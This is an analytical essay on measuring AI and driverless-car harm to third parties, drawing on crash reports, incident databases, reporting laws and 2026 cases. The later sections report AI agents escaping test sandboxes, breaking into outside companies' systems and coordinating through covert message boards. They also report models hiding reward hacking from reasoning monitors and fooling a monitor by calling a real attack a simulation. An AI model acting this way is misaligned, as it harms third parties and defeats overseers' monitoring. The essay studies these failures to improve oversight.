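A company has five days to report a crash in which someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag inflates, or a driverless car needs towing. The same deadline applies if the car hits a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist, even if the person is unhurt. Under the refinery standard, by contrast, an injury to a neighbour has to be worse than an injury to a worker before it counts.

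Driverless car companies must report many of the less serious crashes by the middle of the following month. The rules also cover crashes that the car helped to cause without touching anyone. A company can't delay a report until it has verified an allegation. NHTSA publishes the reports every month with some details removed.

Near misses are worth recording because they can be precursors to harm, as when a car repeatedly stops a foot short of people at crossings. But in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA declined to require reports of them because this would add to companies' work. The agency already expects about 5,400 driverless-car crash reports a year, and there could be far more near misses. However, these cars record their surroundings all the time, so software could probably identify sudden braking near pedestrians with little work by staff.

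NHTSA also declined to require companies to report how far their cars drive. It sees the order as a way to detect defects early, and it can request mileage later if it investigates. That is a reasonable use of the reports, but the public can't calculate a crash rate for a company that doesn't publish its mileage.

The reports also depend on what companies know. Driver-assistance systems, which steer and brake under a human driver's supervision, are mostly in private cars, so their makers may not hear about a crash unless the owner tells them. A manufacturer whose cars automatically send back crash data may therefore report more crashes than one whose cars don't, even if its system is safer.

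A company may also fail to report everything it knows. In 2023 a driverless car run by Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Cruise later reached a settlement with NHTSA over its failure to report the crash fully.

### Waymo's injury figures

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, publishes its mileage and its crashes. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares the number of crashes they had with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

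| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | about 1,023 | about 182 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |
| Injury involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Injury involving a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Waymo counts a crash if anyone involved is hurt, because it didn't want to focus too much on its own passengers. This makes its figures unusually useful for measuring harm to third parties. Waymo did the analysis itself, but it used federal crash reports, so other researchers can check the results.

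The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, has done its own comparison of Waymo with human drivers. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read descriptions of crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They found that Waymo had 68% fewer such crashes per mile, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries.

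That study covered only about 50 million Waymo miles and has much less evidence on pedestrians and cyclists. Waymo's cars had one police-reportable crash with a pedestrian, compared with about four expected for human drivers. They had three with cyclists, compared with an expected two or three. Neither difference is statistically significant. The larger reductions that Waymo reports for these groups may well be right, but so far the evidence for them comes mainly from the company's own analysis.

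Teoh and colleagues also found that nearly half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty. An empty car lowers the overall injury rate because nobody inside can get hurt, but it doesn't make the street safer for a cyclist. Separate figures for people outside the car avoid this problem.

*Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, while its crash rate per mile fell. Whether people in the city are safer overall depends partly on how many of Waymo's miles replaced human driving. Waymo's rate of injury crashes is about 18% of the human rate (0.67 / 3.77), so on similar roads its cars would reduce the total number of injury crashes if more than about 18% of their miles replaced human driving.

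### What can 271 million miles show about deaths?

Waymo doesn't report deaths separately, and says this is because it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison. By a rough calculation, its cars would have had about six fatal crashes at the human rate in the IIHS study by June 2026. Waymo could be 95% confident that their true rate was lower only if they had had no more than one. Even if its cars were half as likely as human drivers to be in a fatal crash, there would be only a one in five chance that they would have had so few.

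The serious-injury figure is reassuring, since it includes deaths and covers only about three crashes. But a low rate of separate crashes can't rule out a failure that affects many cars at once. Waymo's cars share software, so a faulty update could make hundreds of them misread the same signal on the same morning. Driving more miles with sound software does little to help estimate the chance of a bad update. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in 2020. By the rule of three, six years without a fleet-wide disaster would be consistent with one every two years.

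Waymo also combines results from different versions of its software, because splitting them would leave too few crashes to analyse. This is a fair way to judge its record so far, but it could hide the fact that a new version was more dangerous than the last.

The comparison also excludes freeways. On 17 November 2026, KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reported that the state had ordered Waymo to stop driving on freeways. Waymo said the stoppage followed recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. Its excellent figures for city streets couldn't have revealed a problem with freeway roadworks. And if a car drove into a work zone but hit nothing, the incident wouldn't count as a crash under the federal order.

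A count of deaths would also need careful interpretation. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that a man in Dallas died in August 2026 after another car hit him and he struck a Waymo in the opposite lane. A company should report such a death even if its car could have done nothing to prevent it. But when there are only a few fatal crashes, one or two like this could make a safe fleet look much more dangerous.

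IIHS's president concluded that Waymo's driverless cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" (IIHS, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). This seems right for ordinary crashes on the streets studied, but it would be a mistake to extend it to every driverless car company or to disasters that have never happened.

### What Robodebt's managers counted

Australia's Robodebt scheme used much simpler technology. Between 2015 and 2019, the government compared the earnings people on benefits had reported with their yearly income in tax records. Software spread the yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights, even though benefits depended on what people earned in each fortnight.

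Suppose a student earned A$800 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half. The student's yearly income would be A$10,400, or A$400 a fortnight on average. The software would wrongly suggest that the student had hidden A$400 of income in every fortnight on benefits. The government would then expect the student to find old payslips or repay money that might not be owed.

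The government had promised savings of more than A$1 billion, and the scheme's managers counted reviews completed, debts raised and money saved. A false debt improved these figures as much as a real one did, and improved them further if the person paid without arguing.

There were plenty of signs of harm. People complained, and from 2017 members of an appeals tribunal ruled that averaging didn't prove that someone owed money. The department kept sending out debts and didn't appeal against those early rulings, though an appeal would have tested the method in court. The government eventually agreed to repay or cancel about A$1.7 billion of debts for more than 400,000 people. A royal commission that reported in 2023 heard from the families of people who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

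Most of the victims were not strictly third parties, because they had claimed benefits from the department pursuing them. The scheme is still strong evidence that an organisation can count its own gains as success while harming other people. Officials had records of the harm in complaints and tribunal rulings, but their main targets gave them no reason to act on those records.

### What do companies have to report?

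Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) found in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that, apart from rules for particular industries, only the EU, California and New York had passed laws requiring reports of harm from AI as of May 2026. The table compares these laws with the American crash-reporting order. In the EU's terms, a provider is the company that develops an AI system or puts it on the market under its own name.

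| Rule | Who reports | What they report | How fast | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US crash order | 106 named vehicle companies | Crashes with certain injuries or damage, or a strike on someone outside a car | 5 days, or monthly | No |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models | Catastrophic harm, deaths or injuries from stolen or uncontrolled models, dangerous deception by a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Only dangerous deception |
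| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Large developers of such models | Similar events | 72 hours | Much as in California |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers, whom deployers must inform | Deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, breaches of fundamental rights, major disruption to infrastructure | 2 to 15 days | No |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice, powerful general-purpose models | Developers | Similar harms, plus serious security breaches | 2 to 15 days | Only as background to a serious incident |

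The American laws on powerful models set a very high threshold for harm. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) explains that SB 53 and the RAISE Act define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage. Under SB 53 the damage has to come from a single incident, so a fraud made up of 100,000 separate thefts probably wouldn't qualify, however large the total.

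In California, the threshold for reporting a death or injury is much lower if the developer has lost control of the model or someone has stolen it. If a model broke into a stranger's computer, as some have done during tests, the break-in wouldn't by itself trigger a report if nobody was hurt.

The EU sets a lower threshold, since one death is enough. Its definition covers anyone the system harms, customer or not. But the new rules for many high-risk uses don't start until December 2027, so this part of the law will probably produce few reports before then. Mengesha and colleagues also argue that the definition leaves out many harms that most people would consider serious.

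All of these laws count harm to outsiders. Their main weakness is that many harms don't have to be reported, either because they are too small or because the laws don't cover the kind of system that caused them. The fraud that used an imitated voice against the grandmother would probably fall outside every rule in the table, because it isn't a car crash or a catastrophe, and the voice app is unlikely to be a high-risk system or a powerful general-purpose model.

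Near misses get even less attention. A refinery can learn from a relief valve that opens in time, but these laws often don't require a developer to report that it caught someone trying to build a weapon with its model.

Reports that regulators do receive may not help anyone else. In the EU, reports go to different authorities, which don't have to combine or publish them, and the two American laws on powerful models don't require publication either. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that a draft of the EU's code called for developers to report the chain of events and root cause of each serious incident. A rival would need this information to avoid the same accident, so keeping all of it private would waste much of its value.

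### What public databases miss

Volunteers, researchers and the OECD have tried to fill the gap with public databases of AI incidents. These are the best general record of harm to third parties because they aren't limited to customers. But they mostly contain incidents that journalists have reported.

Mengesha and colleagues point out that the number of recorded incidents mixes together three things: how much people use AI, how often it causes harm and how much of that harm anyone reports. For one kind of harm,

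recorded incidents = E × h × q,

where E is the number of uses, h is the chance of harm per use, and q is the share of harms that reach the database.

Suppose people use a system a million times in the first year, one use in 10,000 causes harm, and 10% of those cases reach the database. The database then records 10 of the 100 incidents. The next year people use the system three million times, but only one use in 20,000 causes harm. If press interest raises the share recorded to 20%, the database records 30 of the 150 incidents. The recorded count has tripled, while the actual number of incidents has risen by half and the risk of harm per use has halved.

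The share of harm that is recorded can also fall. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that public interest in AI brings in more reports at first, but that journalists may lose interest in individual failures as AI becomes routine. It suggests that growing under-reporting is probably the stronger effect. If so, a database could show a steady number of incidents while the harm grew.

Counting the cases in the database is also hard. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for cases in which chatbots had encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. They found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Of those 12, only six were about individual people, while three described safety tests and three were composites, including one based on an OpenAI statement about its users.

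The researchers estimated that those 12 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases of harm. Entries had risen sixfold, but estimated cases had risen at least 5,000-fold, largely because a few entries in 2025 covered huge groups of people. Neither increase is a good estimate of how much more dangerous chatbots had become.

Duplicates cause a similar problem. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) drew 9,705 news articles from three databases without removing incidents that appeared in more than one. Even the official American crash reports contain duplicates. Teoh and colleagues found only 977 separate incidents in 1,692 records, because companies had sent updates and sometimes several firms had reported the same crash.

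News coverage also gives more attention to certain companies and victims. Allmendinger and colleagues, who compared incidents with corporate risk disclosures, warn that the databases over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies. Among companies that file with the American financial regulator, only Alphabet had more incidents in their data than OpenAI. OpenAI's high count may reflect its fame and number of users as much as the danger of its products.

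According to *Scheming in the wild* (2026), incidents are more likely to reach a database if they are new, emotional or deadly, and adding them can take months. A database is therefore a poor way to spot an attack while it is spreading.

Incident records may miss slow harms entirely. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children and found that the records over-represent sudden, alarming events. A child may gradually become dependent on a chatbot without any single event that a journalist could report. None of the records contained a child's own account, because every case came through someone else, such as a reporter, a lawyer or a company.

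Mengesha and colleagues suggest starting with a precise question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count and over what period. For fraud that uses imitated voices, a researcher could combine census figures on age with surveys of how many people have encountered it. A survey could reach the grandmother even if she had never told her bank. If the plausible answers differ by more than a factor of 100, Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate, so that nobody mistakes missing data for an absence of harm.

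Surveys can't find everyone AI has harmed, though. If an employer's software wrongly rejects a job applicant, they may receive the same email as other rejected applicants and have no reason to suspect that AI was involved.

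## Have AI safety figures looked good while the danger grew?

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems during safety tests. Nobody died and the known damage was limited, so the incidents were closer to precursors than to disasters. But the victims were third parties, and both companies have since published detailed accounts of what they knew beforehand.

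An AI incident would closely match Texas City only if managers had relied on a reassuring safety figure while a danger it missed was growing.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

Developers measure hacking ability by giving AI agents problems to solve in a sandbox, an isolated environment that should have no route to outside systems. They switch off some of the safeguards that customers' versions have so they can measure the model's full ability.

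According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents taking one of these tests got out of the sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, to look for answers to the test. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release was responsible for most of the activity.

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code, according to OpenAI's technical report. They also used an application owned by a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and a user's account on another firm's storage service. The affected firms and users were all third parties to this harm, although OpenAI was a customer of Hugging Face.

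OpenAI had several warnings.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission | Leaders who handled the July response didn't know about the board or its significance |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alarm, which staff traced to a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop |
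| 5 July | Staff found that agents had taken over an internal service | OpenAI removed their access and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | A new alarm led staff to the agents' activity | OpenAI stopped the test and told Hugging Face |

OpenAI therefore made the connection nine days after the agents first broke into Hugging Face and about eight weeks after its staff first saw the message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, each in a separate sandbox, used the board between 7 and 13 July.

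The danger had been growing. Attempts to probe forbidden parts of OpenAI's systems and unauthorised messages between agents both became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. OpenAI discovered these trends only when it later went back through the records, much as investigators at Texas City found years of dangerous start-ups in computer records that managers hadn't examined.

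OpenAI already had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of trouble. It used them on many training runs and most of its staff's coding agents, but not on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI improved the monitors after studying what the agents had done.

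A manager who looked only at the test scores also couldn't have told that the agents had broken into another company. Many of the agents already had the answer they needed but kept attacking because they wrongly expected the scoring software to demand more, and the extra hacking didn't improve their scores.

A safety figure for ChatGPT would not have revealed much either. After the incident, OpenAI measured how readily a model attacked the company's systems during this kind of test. The attack rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. A figure that was accurate for ChatGPT could therefore have been a hundred times too low for the tests that harmed Hugging Face.

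This case closely resembles BP's neglect of precursors, but is less like its misleading injury rate. OpenAI's staff had real warnings and underestimated them, but there is no sign that anyone continued because of a good safety score.

### Anthropic's delayed discoveries

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs. Within a day, staff had found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations. An outside company, Irregular, had built the tests. The models' instructions said there was no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the models connected.

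In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and got into a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 put a malicious program in a public software library. The library removed it in less than an hour, but fifteen systems had already run it. One belonged to a security company that had no connection with the test, and the model used what it obtained there to get further into that company's systems.

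Neither of the two victims Anthropic could reach at first had noticed anything. The earliest of the three incidents happened in April, about three months before the review.

That review also missed a case in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into real systems in January. Anthropic staff discovered it in August while gathering records for METR. The company then searched roughly 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

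Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. A faulty connection can't explain this case, because the institute had given the model internet access on purpose.

Earlier in the year, Anthropic had rated the risk of catastrophe from misbehaviour by Opus 4.6 as "very low but not negligible". METR (2026) reviewed that assessment and agreed, though it suspected that some bad behaviour had gone undetected. Neither organisation knew at the time that an early version of the same model had already attacked real targets. The rating may well have been right anyway, since the January break-in fell far short of a catastrophe.

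### The score that helped Anthropic choose Mythos 5

Of these incidents, Anthropic's choice of which version of Mythos 5 to release most closely resembles the disasters. The company had trained two versions, but only one received extra training on impossible tasks, in which it earned a reward only for accepting failure and leaving the obstacle alone.

Employees found the version without this training much more usable. It did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the drop was no bigger than the variation Anthropic had seen between earlier training runs, and the model still scored about as well as its predecessor, Mythos Preview. Anthropic released that version, but now considers leaving out the training a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour.

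After the break-ins, Anthropic built a simulated test in which the only solution lay outside the systems the model had permission to attack. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. The seven other Claude models in the comparison did so in 12% to 39% of runs.

These percentages are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because the testing software tried to provoke bad behaviour. Still, the gap between Mythos 5 and the others is very large, and the standard tests had given little sign of it. Anthropic had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. It admits its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

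Here a reassuring score did influence a decision and miss a danger to third parties, but the mistake was narrower than BP's. BP used cuts and falls to judge the risk of an explosion, while Anthropic did measure misbehaviour by the model, but under the wrong conditions. Similarly, the weekly tests on the Deepwater Horizon checked the blowout preventer but not its emergency system.

Anthropic has since added tests based on the incidents. These should help it catch a repeat, but they could give false comfort about new kinds of failure. Anthropic acknowledges that other gaps probably remain.

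### The European Commission steps in

By mid-October 2026, the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*. On 4 December, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both as soon as that month.

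EU law requires developers of powerful models to report serious incidents, but some lawyers argue that its research exemption covers this kind of testing. If they are right, the law might protect a company from a break-in by an agent working for a customer, but not from the same break-in by the same agent during a test.

### How Google's figure improved while the model got worse

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers search this text for signs of cheating. A coding model might write that it will make a program pass its tests without fixing the bug. Specialists call this kind of cheating reward hacking, because the model earns the reward without doing the task properly.

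*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for such shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. The table gives the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Talk of shortcuts in the reasoning | Down 61% |
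| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who followed only the model's reasoning would have thought that cheating had fallen by more than half, when it had probably increased. If the signs in the solutions are a good guide to the number of shortcuts, the number taken silently roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1).

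The model could avoid the penalty by giving up shortcuts or by not writing about them, and it learned to write about them less. In a comparable run without the penalty, the model wrote about shortcuts about as often throughout, so the penalty probably caused the decline.

This is the clearest case of a safety figure improving without the behaviour improving, because Google measured the behaviour separately and had a comparison run. The evidence from Texas City is less clear. Staff there had a similar reason to keep quiet, because they feared the consequences of reporting incidents, but nobody knows how many they didn't report.

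It is also a small case. The run was not used for any model that Google released, and Google found the problem itself. There is no evidence that a manager relied on the misleading figure or that the shortcuts hurt anyone outside the company. Google cites the result as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning.

A model's written reasoning can mislead a monitor even without a penalty. Anthropic ran one of its existing monitors on the records of the Mythos 5 break-in, and the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. In its reasoning, the model had repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation, so the monitor treated the attack as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions.

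Anthropic's staff had made a similar mistake. In July they described the incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures, largely because the models had written that their targets were simulated. The company withdrew that conclusion in September, after rerunning parts of the Mythos 5 incident with stronger hints that the internet was real. The model mostly carried on until the evidence was unmistakable.

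### When a model suspects a test

A good score is reassuring only if the model behaves similarly outside the test. In November 2026 Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and the model used files or passwords from outside it in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was in a test. Anthropic says this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*.

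Suppose a model breaks the rules 1% of the time when it suspects a test and 20% of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in half of the test runs, its measured rate is 10.5% (0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 20%). If a new version has the same two underlying rates but suspects a test in 95% of runs, its measured rate falls to about 2%. The measured rate has dropped by about four-fifths, but the new version is just as dangerous when it doesn't suspect a test.

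Suspicion can also make a score look worse. In Anthropic's simulation of the break-ins, models treated something about the situation as fake in every run where they did severe harm. Developers therefore can't correct for suspicion by adding a fixed margin to every score. Anthropic has repaired or removed many faulty training tasks since Mythos 5, so some of the fall from 39% to 3.1% is probably real, but the score alone can't show how much.

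### Can a company follow its safety process and still fail?

Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that AI developers could complete every safety process and still drift towards disaster. Their title comes from research on the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers knew that hot gas had damaged seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights, but each time the shuttle came back safely, the damage seemed more acceptable. The night before Challenger's last launch, the engineers who wanted to delay had to prove that flying was unsafe, when their managers should have had to prove that it was safe.

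On this account, drift can happen without anyone being reckless or dishonest. Barkett and colleagues identify four causes, and the table compares their examples from past disasters with the 2026 incidents.

| Cause of drift | Past disaster | Possible parallel in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure to produce | Boeing adapted the 737 because designing a new plane would have been slower and dearer | Anthropic preferred the more usable version of Mythos 5 |
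| Past success treated as proof | Safe shuttle flights made damaged seals seem acceptable | Anthropic judged a lower score against the normal variation in earlier models |
| Warnings that don't reach decision-makers | Operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant dealt with odd events informally | An OpenAI team saw the message board weeks before leaders understood it |
| Weak independent oversight | Boeing's employees did much of the 737 MAX's safety certification for the regulator | Developers design and run many of the tests that their own models must pass |

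The choice of Mythos 5 fits the argument best. Anthropic tested the model, found a small decline, compared it with past results and considered what users would want. Each step was reasonable, and there is no sign that anyone broke a rule. But a drop within the normal range could be chance or a real decline. By treating it as acceptable, Anthropic in effect asked for proof that the model was worse, as Challenger's managers had asked for proof that the launch was unsafe.

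The Hugging Face incident, which Barkett and colleagues cite, supports their argument less well. OpenAI wasn't running its reasoning monitors on those tests, so the incident doesn't show a complete safety process failing. The wrongly connected sandboxes at Anthropic's partner were also an ordinary mistake that a proper check would have caught.

Barkett and colleagues chose their disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they acknowledge that such cases can't show how often drift ends in failure. The four causes are still useful things to look for inside an AI company.

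### Do the disclosures show the system working?

A more hopeful reading is that the companies found these problems while the damage was small, told the public and changed their practices. The security company Sophos says Anthropic's decision to audit itself and publish the results "earns trust", although it thinks Anthropic could have moved faster.

Both companies also made real sacrifices. OpenAI locked away the research model and put its largest planned training run of this kind on hold. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic paused some training while it improved its monitoring and sandboxes, and moved about 150 product engineers to teams working on security, reliability and privacy. Anthropic also agreed to an investigation by METR with wide access to its records and staff. Much of the evidence against Anthropic's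 tests comes from Anthropic itself, which voluntarily disclosed how it had chosen between the two versions of Mythos 5.

This reading is persuasive about what the companies did once they understood the problem, but much less persuasive about how they found it. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in only after Hugging Face had announced it. Anthropic started looking two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. No drop in a published safety score drew attention to any of the incidents at either company.

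OpenAI also kept another incident private. Seetharaman and Satter (2026), in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, reported on 4 September that agents had taken over a German site that anyone could edit and turned it into a message board. OpenAI officials had known for weeks. Satter (2026) reported that the company confirmed the incident the next day and said such events called for more transparency. An AI-written summary in the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) puts the number of messages at more than 18,000.

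Within days, volunteers had found more sites where agents had gathered, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Outsiders could find these sites because the messages were on public pages, but they couldn't have found the January break-in by Opus 4.6 this way because the evidence was in Anthropic's private records. Anthropic's own search of 481 million records is reassuring on this point, but it relied on Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged.

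## Which indicators would show rare AI harms to third parties?

OpenAI took nine days to discover that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic took about three months to find the earliest of the three break-ins it disclosed in July 2026. Better indicators might have warned both companies sooner. AI companies have no agreed set of indicators for this kind of harm, but researchers and engineers have published proposals that would help build one.

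### Matching safeguards to the danger

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method behind SaferAI's grades of developers' safety policies. A developer begins with a risk tolerance, a level of risk it commits not to exceed, such as a 1% chance a year of causing $500 million in economic damage. Ideally regulators would set this limit, because it represents how much risk society is willing to accept.

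The developer then needs key risk indicators, such as a model's score on a hacking test, to measure the danger, and key control indicators, such as the number of conversations a month that get past the safeguards, to measure how well the safeguards work. When a risk indicator reaches its threshold, the corresponding control indicator must meet its own threshold. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* gives a fictional example in which a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, needs a specified level of security to stay within the tolerance.

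The safeguards a model needs depend on the risk limit and on how dangerous the model would be without them. Suppose the limit is a 1% chance a year of causing such damage, and a model without safeguards would have a 5% chance. The safeguards must remove at least 80% of the risk (1 − 1/5). If a more capable model raises the chance to 20%, they must remove at least 95% (1 − 1/20). If the best available safeguards remove only 90%, the remaining chance is 2% a year, and the developer would have to stop work on the model until the safeguards improve.

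This protects third parties better than a limit on the company's own losses would, because $500 million of damage counts in full whoever suffers it. However, it is hard to know whether a test score means a 5% or a 0.5% chance of disaster. Campos and colleagues suggest asking experts which hacking tasks a model would have to perform to raise a criminal group's chance of success by a given amount, though they acknowledge that such links are still hard to establish.

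Test scores also go out of date. By July 2026 the best models scored about 93% on Cybench, and Anterola and colleagues rejected it as an indicator because it had saturated. The threshold in the fictional example lasted less than a year and a half.

### How much harm would a model add?

Anterola and colleagues start from the harm itself. For each kind of attack, they estimate

expected harm per year = N × P × h,

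where N is the number of attempts a year, P is the chance that each one succeeds, and h is the average harm from a success. They then subtract the harm that would have happened without AI. Suppose criminals make 10,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed, and each success costs the victim $100,000. The expected harm is $20 million. If AI helps them make 15,000 attempts and succeed in 3%, it rises to $45 million, so AI has added $25 million.

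The estimate also depends on who can use the model. Limiting access to vetted customers should reduce the harm, while letting anyone download the model may increase it, because people can remove its safeguards. Anterola and colleagues estimate that a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion of harm a year if it were open to the public. Restrictions would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public level to bring that below $1 billion.

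These figures are only illustrative. The researchers chose many of the inputs themselves and left out AI's help to defenders. They also scaled everything to an estimate of global cybercrime that could be between $100 billion and $1 trillion a year.

Even an accurate total could hide a growing danger. About 73% of the $68 billion comes from common attacks, such as phishing emails, by less skilled criminals. If better email filters halved that part while the harm from more skilled attackers doubled, the total would fall by about 10%. A developer should therefore report each kind of attack separately.

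The proposed trigger for stronger safeguards applies once a model can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, regardless of the dollar figures. No model managed this before 2026. GPT-5.5 then did it in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six of ten, so a shared trigger would have applied to both. OpenAI's policy led it to add safeguards for GPT-5.5, but Anthropic's policy had no threshold for hacking, so any restrictions on Mythos Preview were the company's own choice.

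However, ten attempts may be too few. The proposal requires the lower bound of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, and a single success always achieves that. But the rule can easily miss a model that succeeds only occasionally. A model with a true success rate of 10% has a 35% chance of failing all ten attempts. With 30 attempts, that chance falls to 4%.

### Testing a claim about safety

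UL 4600, a standard for self-driving cars and other autonomous products, requires a company to write a safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the product is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) explains how the company uses safety performance indicators to check the argument against what happens on the road.

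Each indicator compares a measurement with a threshold to test one claim. A company might claim that its cars reliably detect pedestrians at night, and set a limit of one missed pedestrian in 10,000. If the cars miss more than that, the claim is false and the company has to respond. It might reduce the cars' speed, keep them out of certain areas or, in an extreme case, take the fleet off the road.

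Some claims make sense only for a fleet. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) gives the example of a limit of one incident of a certain type per 100 million kilometres. At that rate, a fleet that drives 200 million kilometres would average two incidents. It would have five or more only about 5% of the time, so five would be a good reason to doubt the claim.

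UL 4600 requires a company to look for signs of trouble before a serious loss, such as an emergency system that takes over unexpectedly often, rather than rely on lagging indicators alone.

A safety case can still omit third parties. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that whoever writes the case has to define what "safe" means. In other industries, regulations and standards constrain that definition, but *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that frontier AI has no comparable set of industry-wide obligations. An AI developer could therefore write a thorough safety case about its customers without making any claim about anyone else, and none of the case's indicators would then test whether third parties were safe.

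### Four tiers for one hazard

Suppose a company claims that its AI agents don't enter or damage strangers' computer systems. The table shows indicators it could use to test that claim. They are illustrative, modelled on API's four tiers for refineries, and are not an existing standard. The sample numbers are invented for a company whose agents run 20 million sessions with network access in a year, including tests.

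| Tier and event | Denominator | Subject of harm | Who reports it | Sample number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Serious harm outside the company | One year, all agents together | Third parties | Victims or company investigators | 1 |
| 2: Unauthorised entry or lesser damage | Million sessions | Third parties | Victims or staff who check the logs | 12, or 0.6 per million |
| 3: Action beyond the agent's authority that a safeguard stopped | Million sessions | Third parties it could have harmed | Monitoring software, with staff checking a sample | 3,000, or 150 per million |
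| 4: Safeguard repair past its deadline | Repairs due | Third parties, if the safeguard fails | Internal auditors | 9 of 60, or 15% |
| 4: High-risk session with a working monitor | High-risk sessions | Third parties, if nobody notices an attack | Outside evaluator who compares the logs | 97% |
| 4: Minutes taken to stop an agent in a surprise drill | Drills held | Third parties, if staff are slow | Outside evaluator | Median 25, slowest 190 |

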